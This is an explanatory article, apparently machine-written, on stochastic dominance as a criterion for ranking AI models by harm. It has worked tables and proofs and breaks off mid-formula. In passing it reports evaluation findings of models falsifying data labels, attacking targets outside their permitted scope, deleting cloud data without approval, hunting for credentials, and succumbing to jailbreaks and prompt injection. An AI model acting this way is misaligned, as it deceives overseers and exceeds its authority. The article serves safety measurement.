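# Stochastic dominance as a criterion for calling one AI model safer than another

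## What is measured when two AI models are compared for safety?

Stochastic dominance is a criterion for ranking two uncertain quantities by their whole probability distributions. Economists and decision theorists use it to choose between gambles or investments, because options with the same average return can differ greatly in how often they lead to ruin. In AI safety, the uncertain quantity is the harm in a model's responses. Developers and government institutes usually compare two models by an average, such as the share of harmful responses, and call the model with the lower average safer. Dominance is stricter. It requires, roughly, that the safer model do at least as well at every level of severity, or for every evaluator who weighs severe harm more heavily. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) proposed ranking language models this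 way so that rankings would reflect failure modes and rare, high-risk events. Whether dominance adds anything to a comparison of averages depends on what the evaluator measured.

### From a prompt to a number

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five openly available models on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. Each request is a prompt, and a model can respond to the same prompt in different ways. A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it picks one, repeating this step until the response is complete. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely fragment ("greedy"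 sampling), so the same prompt gives the same response. At temperature 1.0, it picks at random according to the model's probabilities. The seed determines these random picks, so the same prompt may produce a refusal with one seed and a usable phishing email with another.

A judge, either a person or another model, then reads the response and gives it a harm score, which is higher for more harmful responses. Angell and colleagues used a judge model that scored each response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The judge in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), also a separate model, gives one of two verdicts, assisted or refused. Finally, the evaluator averages the scores over all prompts and seeds.

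Reducing a model's harm scores to one average discards a lot of information. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 prompts, which gives 3.13 million scores per model that one average would replace. They also counted a response as harmful only if it scored at least 0.75. An average taken after that cut doesn't distinguish a response that scored 0.5 from a flat refusal, or a seriously harmful response from the worst possible one. It also doesn't show whether the harm came from a handful of prompts that always draw harmful responses or from hundreds that occasionally do.

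### Four quantities that go by the name of harm

People who speak of "the model's harm" may have any of four quantities in mind, and evaluators publish versions of all of them.

The most common measure is the harm score of one response, with both the prompt and the seed drawn at random. The distribution of these scores over all prompts and seeds together is the pooled distribution, and its mean is the usual safety average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results of this kind for simulated conversations about mental health, giving the share of all assistant messages that comply with OpenAI's policy.

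Per-prompt risk is the probability, over random seeds, that a model's response to a given prompt is harmful. Each prompt has its own risk, so a model has a distribution of risks across prompts, and estimating even one of them takes many runs. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator of GPT-6 Astra, ran the same simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs (0.17%). Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 runs.

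An attacker who can try again cares about the worst of several responses. If a prompt has risk q and the seeds are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's trained refusals, and a model passes OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests only if it avoids unsafe assistance in every one of n attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts to hijack the model with instructions hidden in outside content would succeed. Its estimates were 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Long conversations can also be judged by their worst response. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a conversation counts as appropriate only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. OpenAI's count of messages would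 rate a long conversation with a single bad reply as mostly compliant.

The last quantity is the total harm over a period of use, the sum of the harm scores of every response in a day or a year. It depends on traffic as well as on the model. Angell and colleagues give the arithmetic for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response: the expected number is one a day. (Their footnote equates this with the probability of at least one harmful response, which is in fact about 63%. The two agree only when the expected number is far below one.)

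A model can do better on one of these quantities and worse on another. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts and a judge that labels each response either safe or harmful. Model A has a 0.1% chance of responding harmfully to each prompt. Model B always responds safely to 998 of the prompts and always harmfully to the other two.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
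| One response from the pooled distribution | 0.1% harmful | 0.2% harmful | A |
| Per-prompt risk | 0.1% on all 1,000 prompts | 0% on 998 prompts, 100% on two | neither |
| Worst of 1,000 responses to one prompt | harmful for 63% of prompts | harmful for 0.2% of prompts | B |
| Expected total over a million queries | 1,000 harmful responses | 2,000 harmful responses | A |

If A gets three times B's traffic, the comparison in the last row reverses, because A then causes 3,000 harmful responses and B causes 2,000. The rows can disagree because they measure different quantities, so a claim of dominance has to name the quantity it is about. Real models can also differ on one measure and tie on another. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful greedy response to 1.6% of the prompts, but when each prompt was sampled 10,000 times, Llama gave at least one harmful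 response to 74.0% of prompts and Qwen to 63.9%.

### The exceedance curve

The exceedance curve lets us compare whole distributions. For each severity level, it gives the probability that a harm score is above that level. It starts at the share of responses with any harm and never rises as the severity level increases. The curves for two more constructed models, C and D, are based on 1,000 responses each, scored on the five-value scale. C has 80 responses at 0.25 and 10 at 0.5, D has 10 at 0.5 and 20 at 1, and all their other responses score 0.

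| Share of responses scoring above | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Both models have an average harm score of 0.025. The average of a score that starts at zero equals the area under its exceedance curve, and curves of very different shapes can enclose the same area. C often causes a little harm, while D causes harm rarely but severely. The curves cross between the first and second rows of the table, so neither model does at least as well as the other at every severity. An evaluator who classifies each score as harmful or not harmful will still find a winner, but which model wins depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.75, C has a harmful rate of 0% and D of 2%. If any score above zero counts as harmful, the rates are 9% and 3%, and D looks three times better.

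Reducing scores to 0 or 1 in this way also removes everything that dominance could add. The exceedance curve stays level at the harmful rate p from 0 up to 1, then drops to zero. Two such curves cannot cross, because the one with the smaller p is lower wherever they differ. Since p is also the average score, comparing the pooled distributions of two models under a yes-or-no judge is the same as comparing their averages. Calling the result "dominance" would only make a refusal rate sound like stronger evidence than it is.

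Testing for dominance can add information beyond a comparison of averages in three cases. The first is graded severity, as with C and D. The second is per-prompt risk, which can take any value between 0 and 1 even when each response is scored only yes or no, so an average can miss how risk is distributed across prompts. The third is total harm over a period, if harms differ in size or failures arrive together, for instance because a working jailbreak spreads and thousands of people send the same prompt in one week. If a million users instead draw their prompts independently and scoring is yes-or-no, the number of harmful responses follows a binomial distribution, and for equal traffic the model with the lower average again has the lower curve throughout. The worst of several yes-or-no scores is also a yes or a no, so its curve again has a single step, but the ordinary average does not determine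 the height of that step.

### How developers report comparisons

Most published comparisons in the second half of 2026 are single rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post on the model's safety preparations, reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes the figure is an average of the average scores from several tests. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results on five tests and their mean, on a scale where 1 is best. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a mean of 0.91, which combines 0.65 on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, with at least 0.96 on each of the other four. Scores that measure degrees of safety may also be published as means. OpenAI's card rates the safety of cyber responses from 0 for clearly disallowed to 1 for safe, and reports averages across eight sources of test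 cases.

Anthropic's September 2026 card also gives intervals for its harmless response rate, the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. The prompts are harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the programming interface with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Claude Fable 5.1 scores 94.67% (± 0.73) and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scores 96.34% (± 0.16). On the claude.ai website, where a system prompt with safety instructions applies, Fable 5.1 scores higher, at 99.53% (± 0.08) compared with 98.54% (± 0.14) for Opus 5. Both differences are too large, given the intervals, to be noise, so which model is safer on average depends on where people use them.

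The intervals don't measure how bad the harmful responses were. Anthropic traces most of the gap on the programming interface to questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but described how to inject more safely. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use, but the judge, following deliberately conservative rules, flagged them for their procedural detail. A yes-or-no score gives such a response the same weight as full instructions for an attack, so the two rates can't show whether Fable 5.1's extra failures are milder than those of Opus 5.

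Government testing works in much the same way. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted the runs in which it attacked targets outside the permitted scope. It found 60 such runs out of 499 when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 out of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Both figures count a yes-or-no outcome, and the difference between them shows how much risk can depend on the wording of a prompt.

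One part of OpenAI's card comes closer to an exceedance curve. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, sampled a new final turn from each model, and had an automated monitor grade any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Severity 4 means an action that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

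| Severity of flag | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.62% of tasks | 19.46% of tasks |
| 3 or higher | 0.063% (34 flags) | 0.135% (73 flags) |
| 4 | none | none |

If no task falls into two severity bands, about 13.7% of Astra's turns and 19.6% of Sol's have some flag. Astra also has a smaller share of turns at severity 3. This comparison is a better reason than any refusal rate to call Astra safer, but it has gaps. Because severities 1 and 2 are merged, the share of turns at severity 2 or higher is unknown, and Astra's could be higher than Sol's. Astra was also flagged more often for searching out credentials, so it did not improve on every kind of misbehaviour. Sampling one turn per task gives almost no information about the risk on any given prompt.

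Both developers have since issued cards for newer models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Mowshowitz reviews Anthropic's next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In the September card, OpenAI wrote that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", without adding "on average". Readers will take such a claim to cover rare severe failures as well as common mild ones. A criterion for saying "safer" without "on average" must specify what relation should hold between the two models' exceedance curves, at which severities, and for which of the four quantities.

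## What do first-order and second-order dominance require?

Write S(t) for the probability that a harm score lies above t, which is the height of the exceedance curve at severity t. Model A dominates model B in first order if

S_A(t) ≤ S_B(t) for every t,

and the inequality is strict for at least one t. Without the strict part, two models with identical curves would each dominate the other. The examples below use single responses from the pooled distribution.

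Suppose a judge grades responses from 0 to 4, and four hypothetical models (unrelated to those in the earlier tables) give 10,000 responses each. The counts here represent exact probabilities, though in a real sample chance alone could easily produce a difference such as 2 responses against 5.

| Model | Responses at severity 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Above 0 | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
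| A | 9,700 / 200 / 70 / 25 / 5 | 300 | 100 | 30 | 5 | 0.0435 |
| B | 9,400 / 500 / 95 / 5 / 0 | 600 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.0705 |
| C | 9,500 / 398 / 100 / 2 / 0 | 500 | 102 | 2 | 0 | 0.0604 |
| D | 9,800 / 120 / 60 / 18 / 2 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 0.0302 |

D has fewer responses than A above every grade, so D dominates A in first order. D's distribution becomes exactly A's if 100 responses worsen from grade 0 to 1, 20 from 1 to 2, 10 from 2 to 3 and 3 from 3 to 4. Whenever one model dominates another in first order, its distribution can be turned into the other's in this way, by only making responses worse. This comparison matches responses by rank, not by prompt, so D may still respond worse than A to some prompts.

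The same condition can be stated in terms of quantiles, by finding the severity on the curve for a given share of responses. For any share r, let q(r) be the lowest severity that at most a share r of responses exceed. Then A dominates B in first order when q_A(r) ≤ q_B(r) for every r between 0 and 1, again with strict inequality for at least one r. For example, at r = 0.25%, D's quantile is 2 and A's is 3. Nitsure and colleagues prefer this form for computation because r always runs from 0 to 1, whatever units the scores have.

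### Why every evaluator agrees

Evaluators may disagree about how much worse a severity-4 response is than a severity-1 response. We can describe each evaluator by a function c, where c(h) is how bad the evaluator considers a response with harm score h. For now, we assume only that c is non-decreasing, which means that an evaluator never considers a more severe harm less bad. An evaluator prefers the model with the lower expected value E[c(H)], where H is the harm score of a random response.

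If c has a slope c′, the cost of a single response is c(0) plus the integral of c′(t) from 0 up to its score h. The slope at t enters that integral only if h is above t, and across random responses this happens with probability S(t). Averaging therefore gives

E[c(H)] = c(0) + ∫₀^∞ c′(t) S(t) dt.

On a graded scale, the integral becomes a sum. Each term multiplies the increase in cost from one grade to the next by the share of responses above the lower grade: [c(1) − c(0)]·S(0) + [c(2) − c(1)]·S(1), and so on.

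One half of the result now follows. If S_A(t) ≤ S_B(t) everywhere, A's integral is no larger than B's, because c′(t) is never negative, so every evaluator weakly prefers A. For D and A, the sum of c over A's 10,000 responses exceeds D's sum by 100 times the first step, plus 20 times the second, 10 times the third and 3 times the fourth. This difference can't be negative, because none of the steps is negative.

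For the converse, suppose every non-decreasing cost function c gives A an expected cost no higher than B's. For any t, one such function assigns 1 to responses above t and 0 to all others. Its expected cost is S(t), so S_A(t) ≤ S_B(t) for every t. First-order dominance therefore holds exactly when every non-decreasing cost function gives A an expected cost no higher than B's.

The first half also covers cost functions with jumps, such as this last one, which jumps at t and has no slope there. Mosler and Scarsini show that an inequality between probabilities of events extends to every function built from the events' indicator functions (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not) by adding them with non-negative weights and taking limits. Apart from the constant c(0), a non-decreasing cost function is built in this way from the events "harm above t". Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Betting on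 Bets*, state the corresponding result for payoffs, where every decision maker who prefers more to less agrees on the ranking.

### Second order compares areas

First-order dominance requires agreement even from an evaluator who considers the step from no harm to mild harm enormous and the step from mild to catastrophic harm trivial. Few people would want that evaluator's disagreement to prevent them from calling one model safer than another. Second-order dominance requires agreement only from evaluators who consider each additional unit of severity at least as bad as the one before.

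Let T(t) be the area under the exceedance curve beyond t, the integral of S from t to infinity. Model A dominates model B in second order if

T_A(t) ≤ T_B(t) for every t,

with strict inequality somewhere. The area has a direct meaning. Put the cost c(h) = max(h − t, 0) into the formula above. Its slope is 0 below t and 1 beyond it, so the expected cost is T(t), the expected harm in excess of t. Guéant (2026), in *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One*, gives the insurance reading: T(t) is the pure premium (the price that just covers expected claims) of a stop-loss contract, which pays whatever part of a loss exceeds t. Actuaries accordingly call this the stop-loss order, and mathematicians call it the increasing convex order. If harm were an insurable loss, the dominant model would never cost more to insure, whatever the deductible.

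For the four models, the areas per 10,000 responses are:

| Model | Beyond 0 | Beyond 1 | Beyond 2 | Beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 435 | 135 | 35 | 5 |
| B | 705 | 105 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 604 | 104 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 302 | 102 | 22 | 2 |

The area changes linearly between grades, so checking these four thresholds is enough. C does not dominate B in first order, because C has 102 responses above severity 1 and B has 100. But C's area is smaller at the first three thresholds and equal at the last, so C dominates B in second order. At severity 1, C's area is smaller by only one unit, 104 against 105.

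First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, because a curve that is nowhere higher than another cannot have more area under it. Second-order dominance implies an average harm score at least as low, because T(0) is that average.

The proof about evaluators follows the same route as before. The slope of a convex cost function never falls, so c′(t) equals c′(0) plus the integral of c″(u) from 0 to t, with c″ never negative. Substituting this into the first formula and changing the order of integration gives

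E[c(H)] = c(0) + c′(0)·T(0) + ∫₀^∞ c″(u) T(u) du.

For a non-decreasing convex c, c′(0) and c″(u) are never negative, so smaller areas give a smaller expected cost. Conversely, the cost max(h − t, 0) is non-decreasing and convex, and its expected value is T(t). So if every evaluator with a non-decreasing convex cost weakly prefers A, then T_A(t) ≤ T_B(t) for every t. Second-order dominance therefore holds exactly when A's expected cost is no higher than B's under every non-decreasing convex cost function. The same argument covers costs with kinks. *The sharp one-dimensional convex sub-Gaussian comparison constant* (2026) recalls that any convex function is a straight line plus a weighted combination of "hinges" max(x − u, 0), so the weights can replace c″.

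We can also turn C into B in two steps. First we take four of C's severity-2 responses, lower two of them to 1 and raise the other two to 3, which spreads out the harm without changing the average. Then we raise the severity of 100 responses from 0 to 1 and of one response from 2 to 3, which gives B. An evaluator with a convex cost function would never consider the first step an improvement, and no evaluator would consider the second one an improvement. *Separation Theorems for Increasing Convex and Weak 3-Convex Orders* (2026) restates the classical theorem behind this, that a second-order comparison of losses can be split into a first-order step and a step with equal means.

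*A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (Guan, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives a result that is closer to how developers change models. Suppose an update raises or lowers each response's harm score and, for every x, does not reduce the average harm of the responses that scored at least x before the update. Then the updated model cannot dominate the old one, and the old one dominates unless the two distributions are identical. This is true even if the update made many individual responses less harmful.

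### The worst-share average

Areas beyond a threshold are hard to explain to anyone who has to act on them. An equivalent form of second-order dominance uses the worst-share average, the mean harm score among a stated share s of the worst responses:

W(s) = (1/s) ∫₀^s q(r) dr.

Finance has several names for it, including conditional value at risk, tail value at risk and expected shortfall. (The last is ambiguous, since some authors use it for the expected amount by which a payoff misses a target.)

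| Model | Worst 0.1% | Worst 1% | Worst 5% | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.50 | 2.35 | 0.870 | 0.0435 |
| B | 2.50 | 2.05 | 1.210 | 0.0705 |
| C | 2.20 | 2.02 | 1.208 | 0.0604 |
| D | 3.20 | 2.02 | 0.604 | 0.0302 |

A dominates B in second order exactly when W_A(s) ≤ W_B(s) for every share s, with a strict inequality somewhere. Guan et al. and Guéant both use this equivalence, which can be proved as follows. For any threshold t, every response scores at most t plus its excess over t, so the harm in the worst share s, which is s·W(s), is at most s·t + T(t). The two are equal when t = q(s), so s·W(s) is the smallest value of s·t + T(t) over all t. Therefore, if T_A is nowhere above T_B, W_A is nowhere above W_B. Conversely, T(t) is the largest value of s·W(s) − s·t over all s, because this difference is largest when the worst share s contains exactly the responses that score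 above t. Therefore, if W_A is nowhere above W_B, T_A is nowhere above T_B. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, derive the same pair of formulas, for payoffs, from the duality theory of convex functions.

They also warn against relying on a single quantile, which finance calls value at risk. This measure always agrees with first-order dominance but can contradict second-order dominance. For example, at a share of 1.01%, C's quantile is 2 and B's is 1. An evaluator who looked only at that percentile would rank B above C, even though C's worst-share average is lower than or equal to B's at every share.

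### Origins in economics, and a problem of signs

Economists developed first-order and second-order dominance to compare investments. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* finds forms of stochastic dominance in use as early as 1932, but dates its real development to 1969–1970. *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999) traces it to work on inequalities from 1934. The two 1969 papers that economists usually cite are *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (Hadar and Russell, 1969) and Hanoch and Levy's paper on the efficiency of choices involving risk.

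A year later, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked when one random quantity is "more variable" than another with the same mean. They considered four possible definitions: the first quantity equals the second plus noise, every risk-averse person likes it less, it has more weight in its tails, or it has a larger variance. The first three are equivalent and define the equal-mean case of second-order dominance. Variance gives a different ordering, and some risk-averse people prefer an option with the same mean and a larger variance. Rothschild and Stiglitz credit both 1969 papers with an alternative proof of the link between areas and preferences. Their "mean-preserving spread", which moves probability from the centre to both tails, is the first of the two moves that turned C into B.

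*Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order* (2009) notes that first-order dominance can compare two distributions with the same mean only if they are identical. If one exceedance curve is never above another and both enclose the same area, the curves must coincide. First-order dominance therefore could not rank the two models in the earlier example, which both averaged 0.025. Under second-order dominance, the model that is often mildly harmful dominates the other.

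In a 1999 paper, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński connected dominance with the simpler practice of scoring an investment by its mean and one measure of risk. They showed that some risk measures, such as the average shortfall below the mean, are consistent with second-order dominance as long as they are not weighted too heavily, whereas variance in general is not. Nitsure and colleagues adopted the paper's notation and several of its results directly for evaluating language models.

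Almost all of this literature treats larger outcomes as better, so copying its formulas for harm scores will give wrong answers. Under the textbook first-order rule, the better option has the lower cumulative distribution function F(t), the probability of an outcome of at most t. If this rule is applied unchanged to harm scores, A dominates D, which is backwards. Anyone who checks an example will notice that error and reverse the inequality.

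Adapting second-order dominance to severity takes more than reversing the inequality. The textbook version measures the area under F from the left up to a threshold, because an investor worries about low outcomes. Keeping that area and only reversing the inequality amounts to comparing areas under the exceedance curve from 0 to t. At severities 1 to 4, these areas are 300, 400, 430 and 435 for A, and 600, 700, 705 and 705 for B. A's area is smaller each time, so this mistaken test calls A safer than B in second order, although A has 30 responses above severity 2 and B has 5. The test has a meaning, but it reflects the wrong preferences, those of people for whom each further unit of severity matters less than the last.

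The safe procedure is to multiply every harm score by −1 and then apply the textbook rules unchanged. *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions* (2025) gives the versions for both gains and losses and confirms that changing the sign converts one into the other. Nitsure and colleagues give better responses higher scores, so their formulas focus on the low end of the scale and also require negated harm scores.

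### Ranked grades and spaced grades

The two criteria also differ in what they require of the severity scale. First-order dominance uses only the probabilities of harm above each grade. Whether the grades are named "none, minor, moderate, serious, extreme" or numbered 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, D still has fewer responses than A above each of them. An evaluator therefore needs to be able to rank severities, but not to say how far apart they are. Arnold and colleagues mention outcomes of this kind, which statisticians call ordinal, as a setting where dominance tests are particularly useful.

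Second-order dominance compares areas, so whether C dominates B depends on the distances assigned between severity grades. C has 102 responses above severity 1, including 2 at severity 3. B has 100, including 5 at severity 3. The area beyond severity 1 is the number of responses above severity 1 times the width of the step from 1 to 2, plus the number at severity 3 times the width of the step from 2 to 3. With equal steps of 1, the areas are 104 for C and 105 for B. If the step from 1 to 2 is twice as wide as the step from 2 to 3, they become 206 and 205, and C no longer dominates. An evaluator who ignores harm up to severity 1 and counts harm beyond it proportionally would then prefer B. B doesn't dominate C either, because it has more responses at severity 3.

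This is a practical problem for scales defined in words. OpenAI's descriptions of grades 3 and 4 in its monitoring of coding tasks show which grade is worse, but it's hard to see how they could show whether the step between them is larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3. Numbering the grades 0 to 4 and computing areas implicitly assumes that the steps are equal.

However, the evaluator does not need to know the exact distances between severity levels. If the steps never get smaller as severity rises, any second-order result computed with equal steps still holds, because a loss function that is convex on the stretched scale is also convex on the original one. The result for C and B holds under a weaker condition, that the step from 1 to 2 is at most one and a half times the step from 2 to 3. A careful report of second-order dominance would state such a limit next to the result.

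Averages also depend on spacing, though people who publish them seldom say so. A's average is lower than B's when every step counts as one unit, but it would be higher if the last step, from 3 to 4, counted as more than 55 units.

### Why some pairs have no order

In their weak form, which doesn't require a strict inequality at any threshold, both criteria are partial orders on distributions. Every distribution weakly dominates itself. If one weakly dominates a second and the second a third, the first also weakly dominates the third, because the inequalities chain together at each threshold. Two distributions that weakly dominate each other are identical. Under first-order dominance, this is because their exceedance curves S are equal. Under second-order dominance, their areas T are equal, and the slope of T at any threshold determines S.

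Both orders are partial, meaning that they can leave some pairs unranked. First-order dominance ranks only one of the six pairs of models in the table, D above A. Second-order dominance adds C above B. The other four pairs remain unranked, including A and B, even though A's average is more than a third lower. Neither dominates the other because A has less area than B beyond 0 but more beyond 1, 2 and 3. A's worst-share average is worse than B's for every share below 3.3% and better for every share above it.

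Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that a change of sign like this means some risk-averse person prefers the first option and another prefers the second. If harm rises with the square of severity, the total harm from 10,000 responses is 785 for A and 925 for B, so A is safer. If harm rises with the cube, the totals are 1,755 for A and 1,395 for B, so B is safer. Both harm functions are convex, and the data can't show which is right. A criterion that requires all risk-averse evaluators to agree therefore can't rank A and B, although relaxed criteria that tolerate small violations rank more pairs.

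A model with any responses at severity 4, the top of the scale, cannot dominate a model with none, in either order, however much better its other responses are. D's average severity is less than half of B's, but D does not dominate B because it has two severity-4 responses.

The unranked pairs are not ties. D and B are unranked, and so are B and A. If both pairs were ties, D and A would also be tied, but D dominates A in first order.

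## When is the average harm score enough, and when does the tail overturn it?

If one model dominates another, in either the first or second order, its average harm score is no higher than the other's. So if model A has a lower average than model B, B cannot dominate A. A bad tail can still stop A from dominating B, in which case neither model dominates the other.

A tail measure can rank the models differently from the average. In the four-model table, A has the lower average score (0.0435 against 0.0705), but if we average only the worst responses from each model, A scores higher than B for every share below 3.3%. For example, the worst 0.3% of A's responses (30 out of 10,000) are five at severity 4 and 25 at severity 3, which average 3.17. B's are five at severity 3 and 25 at severity 2, which average 2.17. Larger shares include more of the mild harm that B causes more often.

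Adding a few more summary numbers, such as the average of the squared scores, generally can't establish that A dominates B. Arnold and colleagues note that no finite number of inequalities between moments (the averages of a score, its square, its cube and so on) implies dominance of any order. An evaluator has to compare the whole curves to establish dominance, and needs a reason to think the rest of the curve doesn't matter before acting on the average alone.

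### When the lower average is enough

One such reason is that both distributions have the same shape. Suppose A's harm scores have B's distribution, shifted down by a fixed amount. A's exceedance curve is then B's curve shifted left, and it is never above B's because exceedance curves never rise. The same is true if A's distribution is B's with every score multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, provided no score is negative. For example, if harm follows an exponential distribution with mean m, the exceedance curve is e^(−t/m), which is lower at every severity t above zero for the model with the smaller m. In such families the mean determines the whole curve, as the harmful rate does for yes-or-no scores, so comparing averages is equivalent to a first-order comparison.

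Normal distributions have a spread as well as a mean. If the spreads are equal, the model with the lower mean dominates in first order. If they differ at all, the curves cross somewhere, because the wider distribution eventually has the higher curve. Say A has the lower mean and the larger standard deviation. The crossing lies the same number of standard deviations above each mean, and that number is

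z = (μ_B − μ_A) / (σ_A − σ_B).

The table keeps B's mean and standard deviation at 1 and A's mean at 0, and varies A's standard deviation.

| A's standard deviation | Severity at the crossing | Standard deviations above each mean | Probability of a score above the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 10 | about 8 in 10²⁴ |
| 1.25 | 5 | 4 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 15.9% |

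In the first row, A technically fails to dominate B, but nobody will ever observe a response that shows it. (Second-order dominance fails too, since the order of the two models' areas beyond a threshold reverses at about 10.9.) In the last row, roughly one response in six lies in the region where A is worse. A strict criterion gives "no order" in both cases, although the average is a good guide in the first and a poor one in the last. These numbers are more relevant to totals over many responses than to individual harm scores, which range from 0 to 4, are mostly 0, and are far from normally distributed.

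The average can also be enough if the two exceedance curves cross only once and A, the model with the lower average, has the lower curve at severities above the crossing. A then dominates B in second order. Beyond any threshold above the crossing, the area under A's curve is smaller because the curve is lower. For a threshold below the crossing, the area beyond it is the average minus the area up to it. A has the lower average, and the area subtracted is at least as large for A because its curve is no lower than B's before the crossing, so the remaining area is again smaller for A. This argument doesn't apply to A and B in the four-model table, because A's curve is higher at the highest severities.

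Finally, the average is enough, whatever the curves look like, for an evaluator whose loss increases linearly with the harm score. If the loss is c(h) = a + b·h with b positive, the expected loss is a + b times the average, so no other feature of the distribution matters. This requires the grades to be correctly spaced.

An evaluator may accept the harm scores and the expected-cost rule and still be averse to risk in harm. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, people should maximise the average of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that this can be any increasing function of the value they care about. Even a strict utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total welfare, could treat an outcome with twice the welfare as having more or less than twice the utility.

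The amount of risk aversion needed to change the ranking depends on the models being compared. A is safer than B if harm rises with the square of severity, but the ranking reverses at a power of about 2.4, so B is safer if harm rises with the cube.

### A million uses

A released model gives many responses. Suppose people use each model a million times, independently, and the harms add up. A's expected total harm is 43,500 and B's is 70,500. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of uses, so it is about 277 for A and 296 for B.

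| Uses of each model | A's expected total | B's expected total | Standard deviation of the difference | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.35 | 7.05 | 4.05 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 43.5 | 70.5 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 435 | 705 | 40.5 | 6.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 43,500 | 70,500 | 405 | 67 |

Over 100 uses, A will fairly often cause more total harm than B. Over a million uses, the chance of this is below 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰, by Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities.

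Strict dominance still fails. B never scores above 3, so its total cannot exceed 3 million, but A's total can if enough of its responses score 4. The probability of that is positive, though it begins with about two million zeros after the decimal point, so A's curve lies above B's at a total of 3 million. An evaluator who required strict dominance of totals would have to refuse to rank A and B for this reason alone, which is hard to justify.

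The argument assumes that total harm is the sum of the scores. Suppose the harm from each response is the cube of its severity score, so that one severity-4 response does as much harm as 64 at severity 1. A million uses of A then do 175,500 units of harm on average, and a million uses of B do 139,500. The gap is nearly 16 standard deviations, this time in B's favour. A large number of uses makes the average harm per use nearly certain, but it doesn't make harm proportional to the score, so it gives an evaluator who weighs severe harm more heavily no reason to accept the ranking by average score.

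Philosophers disagree about whether long-run reasoning justifies maximising expected value. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that the usual arguments for maximising expected moral value don't favour it over risk-averse alternatives, but that considering a whole series of decisions does. Over such a series, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, is sceptical of long-run arguments. The standard ones assume an infinite series of independent gambles, which no one faces, and it isn't clear why a hypothetical series should bind a person who faces a short one.

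A widely used model that answers a million queries a day quickly reaches the long run, at least for ordinary harms. Tarsney's objection to using the average is stronger for harms so rare that they may occur once or not at all during a deployment. The standard arguments for the average also rely on independence, which is doubtful for language models.

### Failures that arrive together

Suppose A gives severity-4 responses only when a certain jailbreak is circulating. The jailbreak circulates in one month out of 20, and in that month 1% of A's responses, which would otherwise have scored 0, score 4. Averaged over all months, A still gives five severity-4 responses in 10,000, so its pooled distribution is the same as in the four-model table and its average is still 0.0435.

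With a million uses a month, A's expected total harm is now 41,500 in a quiet month and 81,500 in a jailbreak month. B's failures remain independent, so its total stays close to 70,500. A causes more harm than B in one month out of 20. The standard deviation of A's monthly total rises from 277 to about 8,700, and the worst 5% of its months average about 81,500, well above B's worst 5%. An institution that can absorb 75,000 units of harm in a month, but not 80,000, would be right to prefer B.

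A larger deployment doesn't help here. If people use both models 100 million times a month, all the totals grow about a hundredfold and A is still worse in one month out of 20. The general formula for the variance of a total of n equally correlated scores is

n·σ²·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ],

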